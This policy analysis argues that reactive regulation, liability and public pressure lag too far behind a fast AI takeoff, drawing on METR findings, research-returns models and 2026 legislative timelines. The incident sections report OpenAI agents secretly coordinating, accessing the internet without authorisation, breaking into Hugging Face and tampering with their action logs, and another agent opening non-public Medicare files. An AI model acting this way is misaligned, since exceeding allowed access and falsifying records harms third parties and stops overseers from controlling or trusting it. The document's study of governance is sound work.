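# Why reactive regulation, liability and public pressure lose force under a fast AI takeoff

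## What is a fast AI takeoff, and how close is one?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that matches human researchers to AI that far surpasses them. None has happened yet. The idea matters to lawmakers and policymakers mainly because a takeoff could be fast. Societies control dangerous technology largely by reacting to harm. An accident leads to an inquiry, injured people sue, voters get angry, and eventually a legislature changes the rules. This process would have time to happen more than once during a thirty-year takeoff, but it might not even start during a two-month one.

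*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines a related term, "intelligence explosion", as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. An intelligence explosion is the usual explanation of how a takeoff, in which AI goes from human-level research to something far better, could be fast.

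Most of the current debate is about a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code running on existing chips. Better chips also help, but the manufacturing and construction they require take years, while a software improvement can be used in further AI research almost immediately.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has trained a model that can do part of its researchers' work, such as writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. The company runs many copies at once and gets more research done than its staff could alone, which means its "effective workforce" has grown. Some of the extra research improves training methods, which leads to a more capable model, and some improves efficiency, which lets the same chips run more copies. The improved model takes over more tasks, the effective workforce grows again, and the next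 model arrives sooner. Journalists and many people in the industry call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), the term Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) uses.

Earlier technologies have helped improve themselves without causing explosive progress. Better computer chips, for example, run better chip-design software. AI may differ in how much of the work machines do, and that share limits how much faster the work can go. If a team hands over half of its work, measured in hours, and machines finish that half instantly, the team takes half as long. Better machines can't reduce the time further while people do the other half at their old pace. If the team hands over nine tenths, the limit rises to ten times the old speed. Full automation removes this particular limit.

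Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, with running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing hardware (or "compute") could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. At full automation, efficiency gains at their current pace would then multiply that workforce a hundredfold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. These figures depend on AI first reaching expert level and full automation, which is a large condition. They also list frictions that might slow the feedback loop, including diminishing returns, scarce compute for experiments and training runs that last three months or more, and they call the evidence on these frictions preliminary and mixed.

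### How fast is "fast"?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard classification of takeoff speeds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He sorted takeoffs by duration because duration limits what people can do. During a slow takeoff, institutions can try a policy, watch it fail and try another. A moderate takeoff leaves time for some response but little for analysis or for building new institutions. In a fast takeoff, the outcome depends on preparations people have already made.

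Bostrom also offered a simple way to think about the causes. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows, he proposed, equals the skilled effort that goes into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement, which he called recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Each better model adds to the research effort, but diminishing returns increase the effort needed for each further improvement. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about which of the two will grow faster.

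Here, "fast takeoff" means one that lasts weeks to months, which is much slower than Bostrom's label implies and overlaps with his moderate class. The argument about governance also holds at this speed, because a court that takes four years to reach a judgment would be too late whether the takeoff lasted ten weeks or ten hours. The distinction still matters because some tools that would be useless in a ten-hour takeoff might have some effect in a ten-week one.

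### Tools before and after harm

We can sort most proposed tools for governing AI by whether they apply before any harm or only after it, and by whether a public body or a private party initiates them.

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public body | A licence that a developer must hold before it releases a model | A law that a legislature passes in answer to a disaster |
| Private party | A developer's promise to halt training if a model reaches a stated level of capability | An injured person's lawsuit for damages |

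The lawsuit is in the private row because the injured person decides whether to bring it, even though a public court then rules. Public pressure, such as a boycott after a scandal, belongs in the same cell. The developer's promise is an example of a trigger commitment, which is a promise or legal rule, fixed in advance, that requires a stated action if a stated event occurs. Legislatures can also write trigger commitments, so the rows are less strictly separated than the columns.

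"Ex ante governance" means requirements that apply before any harm, while "reactive governance" means the rules, lawsuits and pressure that follow a harm or incident. Every reactive tool has a response lag, the time from an event to a binding change in somebody's conduct. The lag is the total time needed to detect the event, trace its cause, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. Ex ante tools also take time to develop, often years, but they have to be in place before the event.

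### What the laboratories report

The companies' own figures show AI doing a large and growing part of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's R&D work that AI completed on its own, with people supervising only from a distance, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. OpenAI and Google have mostly given descriptions rather than numbers. Google says that its staff use AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or research ideas. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

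None of these figures measures how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though it says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. The technology site Tom's Hardware reports that a model from May 2025 made the code run at roughly three times its original speed, and one from April 2026 at about 52 times. It adds that all of Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

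Thomas Kwa (2026) has tried to estimate how much the extra code increases research output. He works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as compact as the old, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total effective output, under every standard economic model he tried. The gain in output is much smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. He offers the result as his own opinion and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, which Anthropic's own caveat gives some reason to doubt.

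### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published better evidence on 5 November 2026 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people that held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

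The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to a passage quoted in The Indian Express. Anthropic's models gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as they had between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's overall estimate was "around twice", though it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

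The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the same benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate what its models could then do, in which case part of the doubling comes from a baseline that is too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to doubt the pooled figure instead. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could still argue that the underlying pace had not changed. Benchmarks also consist of well-specified tasks with checkable answers, so nobody knows how far the finding applies to messier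 work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, with other factors probably playing a larger part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and would alone have brought Anthropic to roughly 1.7 times its old pace. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model put their own productivity at around twelve times what it would have been without AI. The gap between that figure and the overall 1.9-fold acceleration is a good reason not to treat self-reports as measurements of progress.

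Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. He argued, in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public must then rely on METR's judgment about whether AI is the cause, which is the point that matters most for takeoff.

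### A speed-up is not yet a takeoff

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve, which is close to what METR measured. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just under two but described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

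Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's two publications. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, and calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

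Even a confirmed doubling would not be a takeoff. A takeoff starts from AI that matches human researchers, and people still direct the research at Anthropic. McCandlish summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and the staff METR interviewed attributed the gains mainly to AI as an assistant. The doubling could also be a one-time gain, after which Anthropic would keep making two years' progress every year. In an explosion, the pace would keep rising as each model sped up work on the next. One year of scores since October 2025 is too short a record to distinguish a one-time gain from a continuing rise.

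Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not reached the level that would trigger an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times in eleven weeks.

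## Why would governance that waits for harm come too late?

Nobody yet knows whether the faster research at Anthropic is the start of a takeoff, but the argument about governance doesn't depend on the answer. It is conditional. If a fast takeoff happens, tools that start working only after a harm will start too late. The argument has five premises:

1. Speed: the takeoff is short, lasting weeks to months.
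2. Lag: legislatures, courts and the public take a long time to respond to a harm.
3. Warning: evidence of danger arrives late, or stays inside the companies.
4. Irreversibility: nobody can undo some of the possible outcomes.
5. Power: the takeoff strengthens the companies or governments that the rules would restrain.

If a takeoff is over before a response can take effect, reactive governance can't steer it, even if everybody sees the harm on the first day. If the takeoff lasts only somewhat longer than the response lag, a late warning can make the difference. With an eighteen-month takeoff and a twelve-month lag, a warning on the first day leaves time for one response, but a warning in the ninth month leaves time for none.

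Governance that acts after harm can sometimes still work. Courts compensate people years after an injury, and a legislature could tax or break up a company that had grown rich during a takeoff. Late governance fails altogether only if the outcome is irreversible or if the companies or governments responsible have become too strong for anyone to force them to reverse it.

Irreversibility alone can also make reactive governance come too late. If society might not recover from the first serious accident, waiting for it is a bad policy however fast AI advances.

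None of the five premises shows that licences or other rules set in advance would work. A legislature can write a bad rule before harm occurs as easily as afterwards. The case for acting early therefore needs separate evidence that some advance measure would do better than waiting.

### How the argument developed

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made the earliest version of this argument, which did not depend on how quickly a threat develops. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and wars by trial and error, he pointed out, because humanity survived many of each. With an existential risk, he wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." He called the reactive approach unworkable and wanted societies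 to anticipate new threats and make the sacrifices needed to prevent them.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* added a premise about speed, classifying takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast, and a premise about power. *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage's review of the book, describes the power premise as the claim that a single AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals on a global scale. The review also quotes an objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that intelligence is just a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, the power premise is weak even in a fast takeoff, because rivals and governments would be growing stronger at the same time.

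In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed, without arguing for it, that superintelligence was coming, and asked how that prospect should change what people of any political view want from government. They observed that international norms and institutions typically take years or decades to conceive and implement. They therefore wanted governments to be able to make decisions quickly, including constitutional changes, and carry them out worldwide. As an alternative, they proposed an ability to slow AI development until ordinary decision-making could keep up. They recognised that haste has its own risks, and listed rushed, ill-conceived regulation as a problem alongside good regulation that fails to keep pace.

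Technology can accelerate while people and institutions mostly can't. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this mismatch is the problem, rather than speed itself. If every process in history ran ten times as fast, including people's thoughts and conversations, the same events would simply happen sooner. To illustrate the mismatch, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 squeezed into a decade. The Manhattan Project drops its first bomb three months after it starts. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

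Government schedules can be hard to compress, even in an emergency. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration was trying to hurry, but it held a key meeting on emergency authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who give this example, suggest that one reason may be a requirement that the agency announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. That notice period alone would take up more than a quarter of an eight-week takeoff.

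### Returns to research effort

The weakness of these earlier works is that they give no well-supported estimate of how fast takeoff would be. In *Superintelligence 6*, a commentary on Bostrom's chapter about takeoff speed, Grace (2014) doubted his argument for a fast takeoff and suggested measuring how much research output grows as the number of researchers grows. Economists have since tried to do this for AI by estimating the "returns to research effort", written r. Chan and colleagues use r to work out how fast a software-driven intelligence explosion could go.

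Once AI does all AI research, r determines whether growth in the automated workforce outweighs diminishing returns. If r is greater than 1, it does, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a constant rate. If r is less than 1, progress slows.

Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of the software and E for the effective amount of research labour:

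dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much more progress extra labour brings, which is less than proportional if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Under full automation, E is assumed to be proportional to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The ratio λ/β is r.

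The numbers come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who studied the history of three subfields of AI research and got central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent improvements in training efficiency. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months. At that point, progress that takes a year today would take about five weeks.

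The five-week figure describes how fast research would be going after roughly a year and a half of full automation, not how long a takeoff would last. It also depends on r staying at the estimated level and no other bottleneck emerging. Critics who expect a slower takeoff dispute both conditions.

The estimates of r are uncertain. The 90% credible intervals for two of the three subfields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so the data are compatible with progress that fades. Only the third interval, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published in each subfield, which is a crude proxy. Computing power also grew rapidly during the period they studied, so their figures may attribute to software some gains that came from more chips, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training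 run would have the opposite effect.

The equation also predicts infinite progress within about 19 months, because the ever-shorter doublings never add up to more than that. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. But the tenfold speed-up comes only two months before the point where the equation predicts infinite progress, so the calculation is a poor basis for a schedule, though it illustrates well how progress behaves when r is above 1.

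### Counting rounds of correction

How much could institutions do in the time available? A rough answer comes from dividing the length of the takeoff by the response lag:

rounds of correction = length of takeoff ÷ response lag

One round is one complete response, which ends when the developer changes its conduct. The lags below are assumptions, and twelve months is probably optimistic for a new national law.

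| Length of takeoff | Response lag | Rounds if the warning comes on the first day | Rounds if it comes halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 weeks | 12 months | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 8 weeks | 3 days | 18.7 | 9.3 |

Dividing the length of a takeoff by the time an institution needs to respond gives the number of responses it can complete, and a result below 1 means that no response arrives in time. An institution that needs a year could respond once during the eighteen-month takeoff, with no time to correct a mistake. In the eight-week takeoff, its response would come too late to have any effect, while an institution that could act in three days would complete 18 responses. Bostrom and colleagues proposed two remedies, faster decisions and slower development. Faster decisions help far more in this example, because making the eight-week takeoff twice as long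 would raise the slow institution's count only from 0.15 to 0.3.

Treating every week of a takeoff as equal makes a slow institution look more able to keep up than it is, because progress speeds up. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, a regulator that starts on the first day and takes twelve months to write a rule finishes after the software has doubled in quality more than three times. By then, the rule may well suit a system that the company no longer uses. The next five doublings take about five months.

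On the same assumptions, the pace of research doubles in a little over nine months and reaches ten times its starting level less than eight months later. A government that waits for the doubling and then needs a year to respond would act about four months after the tenfold point. A doubling is also hard to recognise, as METR's wide range of estimates for Anthropic shows.

The length of a takeoff depends on what counts as its end. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention two possible end points, one when AI far exceeds people in almost every area and another when AI does almost all economically productive work. The second would probably come later, because companies would first have to build machines and reorganise workplaces. A government might therefore get several attempts at taxing automated work, but none at stopping a developer from losing control of a system in its own data centre.

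### Who sees the warning, and who can still act?

A developer's staff will usually see the first signs of a takeoff, because the company uses its newest systems internally before it releases them. Chan and colleagues say a company could substantially automate its research without anyone outside knowing. They find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify what companies must measure and report.

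Some warnings do become public. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents were working on cybersecurity tests and were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into another company, Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident was hard to keep private because it had a victim outside OpenAI. Chan and colleagues also raise the danger of agents corrupting the training of their successors. In that case there would be no outside victim to complain, and tampered records could mislead the developer too.

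Even a government that gets the warning may no longer be able to act on it. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A company or state with secret access to much better systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers, and a state could turn a small military lead into a decisive one. Bostrom and colleagues earlier imagined a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal, and asked whether consent would still mean much. The same doubt would apply to a regulator's agreement with a company that had such a system.

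The spread of technology to rivals could preserve some balance. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. Four months is a short gap at today's pace, but in an eight-week takeoff the leader would finish before a rival that far behind had reached the leader's starting point. The power premise therefore depends heavily on the speed premise, and Hanson's objection would be much stronger if takeoff lasted several years.

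Of the five premises, lag may be the one that AI itself changes most. Officials could use AI to analyse incidents and draft rules, and Chan and colleagues recommend preparing for this. How much it would help depends on the danger. In cybersecurity, both attack and defence could move at the speed of AI. In biology, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly but think that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit the speed of good decisions. For example, drafting a legal notice faster would not shorten a 15-day notice period.

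### Older versions of the problem

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society could change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to say what should change. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct later. This is sensible advice when there is time for several corrections, but it loses much of its value in a fast takeoff, which may leave time for only one or none.

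The legal scholar Gary Marchant used the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between emerging technologies and the law (2011). He blamed laws that assume a static world, and legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to adapt. The pacing problem combines the speed of technology with the lag of law, but it doesn't include irreversibility. Without irreversibility, the gap can be harmful but temporary, since the law may eventually catch up.

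The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, describes an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act before they have good evidence may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for it may leave society exposed to serious harm. The five premises leave out the risk of acting early and being wrong. Chan and colleagues partly address the dilemma by proposing to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Governments would need less evidence to prepare a measure than to impose it, but someone would still have to recognise when to activate it.

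The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled the choice between acting and waiting mathematically in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, many sectors of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology can cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe. If a disaster happens, it damages the sectors that have switched, and some of them may be unable to switch back.

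In these conditions the best policy is gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, society should adopt the technology more slowly when it improves faster, because it could do more harm. Private companies adopt too quickly because they don't bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough to fix this.

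The model supports caution about a fast-improving technology whose harms may be irreversible, but it fits a takeoff imperfectly. In the model, the technology improves at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors use it, so society can delay adoption and learn. In a software-driven takeoff, the most important use of AI is in AI research, which drives the improvement. Keeping AI out of hospitals and banks would do little to slow that improvement. Society in the model also becomes more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, and an eight-week takeoff would provide only eight weeks of that evidence.

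## How long do legislators and regulators take to act on an AI incident?

The twelve-month response lag in the examples above was an assumption. Recent AI laws and two incidents from 2026 provide real dates to compare it with.

### From proposal to enforcement

These three laws apply to developers of the most capable models. "Approval" means the EU Council's final vote or a governor's signature.

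| Law | Introduced | Approval | Enforceable | Months to approval | Months in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models) | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 37 | 63 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 | 22 |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, largely after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The EU took 44 months from that release to make the rules enforceable, compared with 63 months from the original proposal. More than two years of this came after the final vote, because the act gave developers until August 2025 to comply and delayed the Commission's power to fine them until a year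 later.

California took only twelve months, but State Senator Scott Wiener had already introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. California took 23 months if we count from the introduction of SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it six months later. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The legislature therefore took up only about a seventh of the time between the act's introduction and its effective date.

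None of these laws began as a response to a particular accident, so the count starts with a written bill and leaves out the earlier work. Even so, the fastest law in the table took the full twelve months.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public a day later. Attribution was quick, taking nine days from the start of the attack.

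MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports an earlier warning sign, METR's finding that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, accuses OpenAI of knowing about the agents' behaviour and letting the tests continue. METR did not establish when the company found out. If Hawley is right, a decision inside OpenAI caused the early delay, and better detection would not have shortened it.

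METR published its independent assessment on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six of those days at OpenAI.

Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his investigation on 9 September with a letter that cited METR's findings. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over records, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen separately asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, as Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Neither request requires OpenAI to change how it runs its tests. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Hawley will lose his chairmanship in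 January, and his successor will decide whether to continue the investigation.

### An investigation that began before the disclosure

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over potential safety risks. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that the investigation had already been running for weeks and had started before OpenAI's disclosure in July. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) also dates the start of the investigation to the summer. An investigation that began before the disclosure would not fit a simple sequence of incident and response.

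The FTC may have started investigating because of Hugging Face's announcement, five days before OpenAI's, or because of something unrelated. OpenAI's admission can't have been the cause. The agency could begin without waiting for Congress because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

The FTC started early but did not send formal demands for documents until 14 October, 95 days after the attack began and, if Walker's account is right, at least 85 days after the investigation did. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency also plans to make executives testify. These steps gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, so an order that changes what a developer does could still be a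 long way off.

The White House moved faster on a different incident. In early October, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, co-led by the FTC's chair, announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Curi describes this as a response to what the force called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Making such an announcement takes far less time than passing a statute, though it may be harder to enforce against a company that refuses to comply.

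### Has Congress passed a frontier AI law?

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, by 1 December 2026, despite many proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the first one after the break-in, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure and more than a month before METR's report. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

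The bill might not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, but the break-in started inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A quick bill can therefore fail to cover the problem that made it urgent, and fixing the definitions would take more time.

If Congress passed the bill on 3 January 2027, when its term ends, and the president signed it that day, the department would have 90 days to write the rules. They would be due in early April, almost nine months after the break-in.

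The other proposals are at various stages:

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, grew out of a draft from June, before the break-in. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It was only an outline on 19 November, when its sponsors were still asking for advice on the text, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).
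- Senate negotiators have discussed a power to block unsafe releases. They had published no text by mid-September, reports Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Committee approval hasn't guaranteed a floor vote either. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that got through House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

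Some of the delay comes from the political calendar. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a session for amending an AI bill before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. By mid-October Congress was away until after the midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January.

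The next Congress may be more willing to act. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will control both chambers, but they will still need a Republican president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both the scope and the timing of any law as uncertain.

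### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Australian documents date the incident 19 June because it was already early morning in Canberra. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the government found no sign that the agent had reached personal health records, and that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

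Emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament document the response almost day by day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, the company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, through a public email address for security tips.

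The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later. They began checking it after the weekend and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, day 110. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

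The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the breach during a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. Australia therefore learned of an intrusion into its own website through OpenAI's voluntary admission, after OpenAI had caused a more visible incident elsewhere. Without the Hugging Face attack, the lag might have been much longer than 84 days, or the response might never have started.

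On 10 November, day 145, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. It plans a dedicated AI regulator with power to impose significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On incident reporting, the review recommends only that the government "consider" making prompt reports mandatory (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Dedicated safety legislation is not due until 2027.

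OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the breach itself. HeadTopics, which reposts news from other outlets, reported in *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* that Australian police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, but this is a company policy that OpenAI could change.

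### Which delays could be shorter?

This table counts days from the start of each intrusion.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI traces the intrusion to its agents | 9 | 55 at most |
| OpenAI tells the public or the affected government | 10 | 84 |
| Legislators formally question OpenAI | 60 | 110 |
| Executive branch takes a major step | 95 (FTC demands documents) | 145 (government accepts recommendations) |
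| New law takes effect | None by day 143 | None; legislation planned for 2027 |

Legislation has been the longest stage in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI found the cause within nine days, while Congress had spent 131 days on the Kill Switch Act by 1 December without a committee vote. In the Medicare portal case, detection was the longest completed stage, at up to 55 days, and the government's review was the second longest, at 47. Legislation will almost certainly take longer than either.

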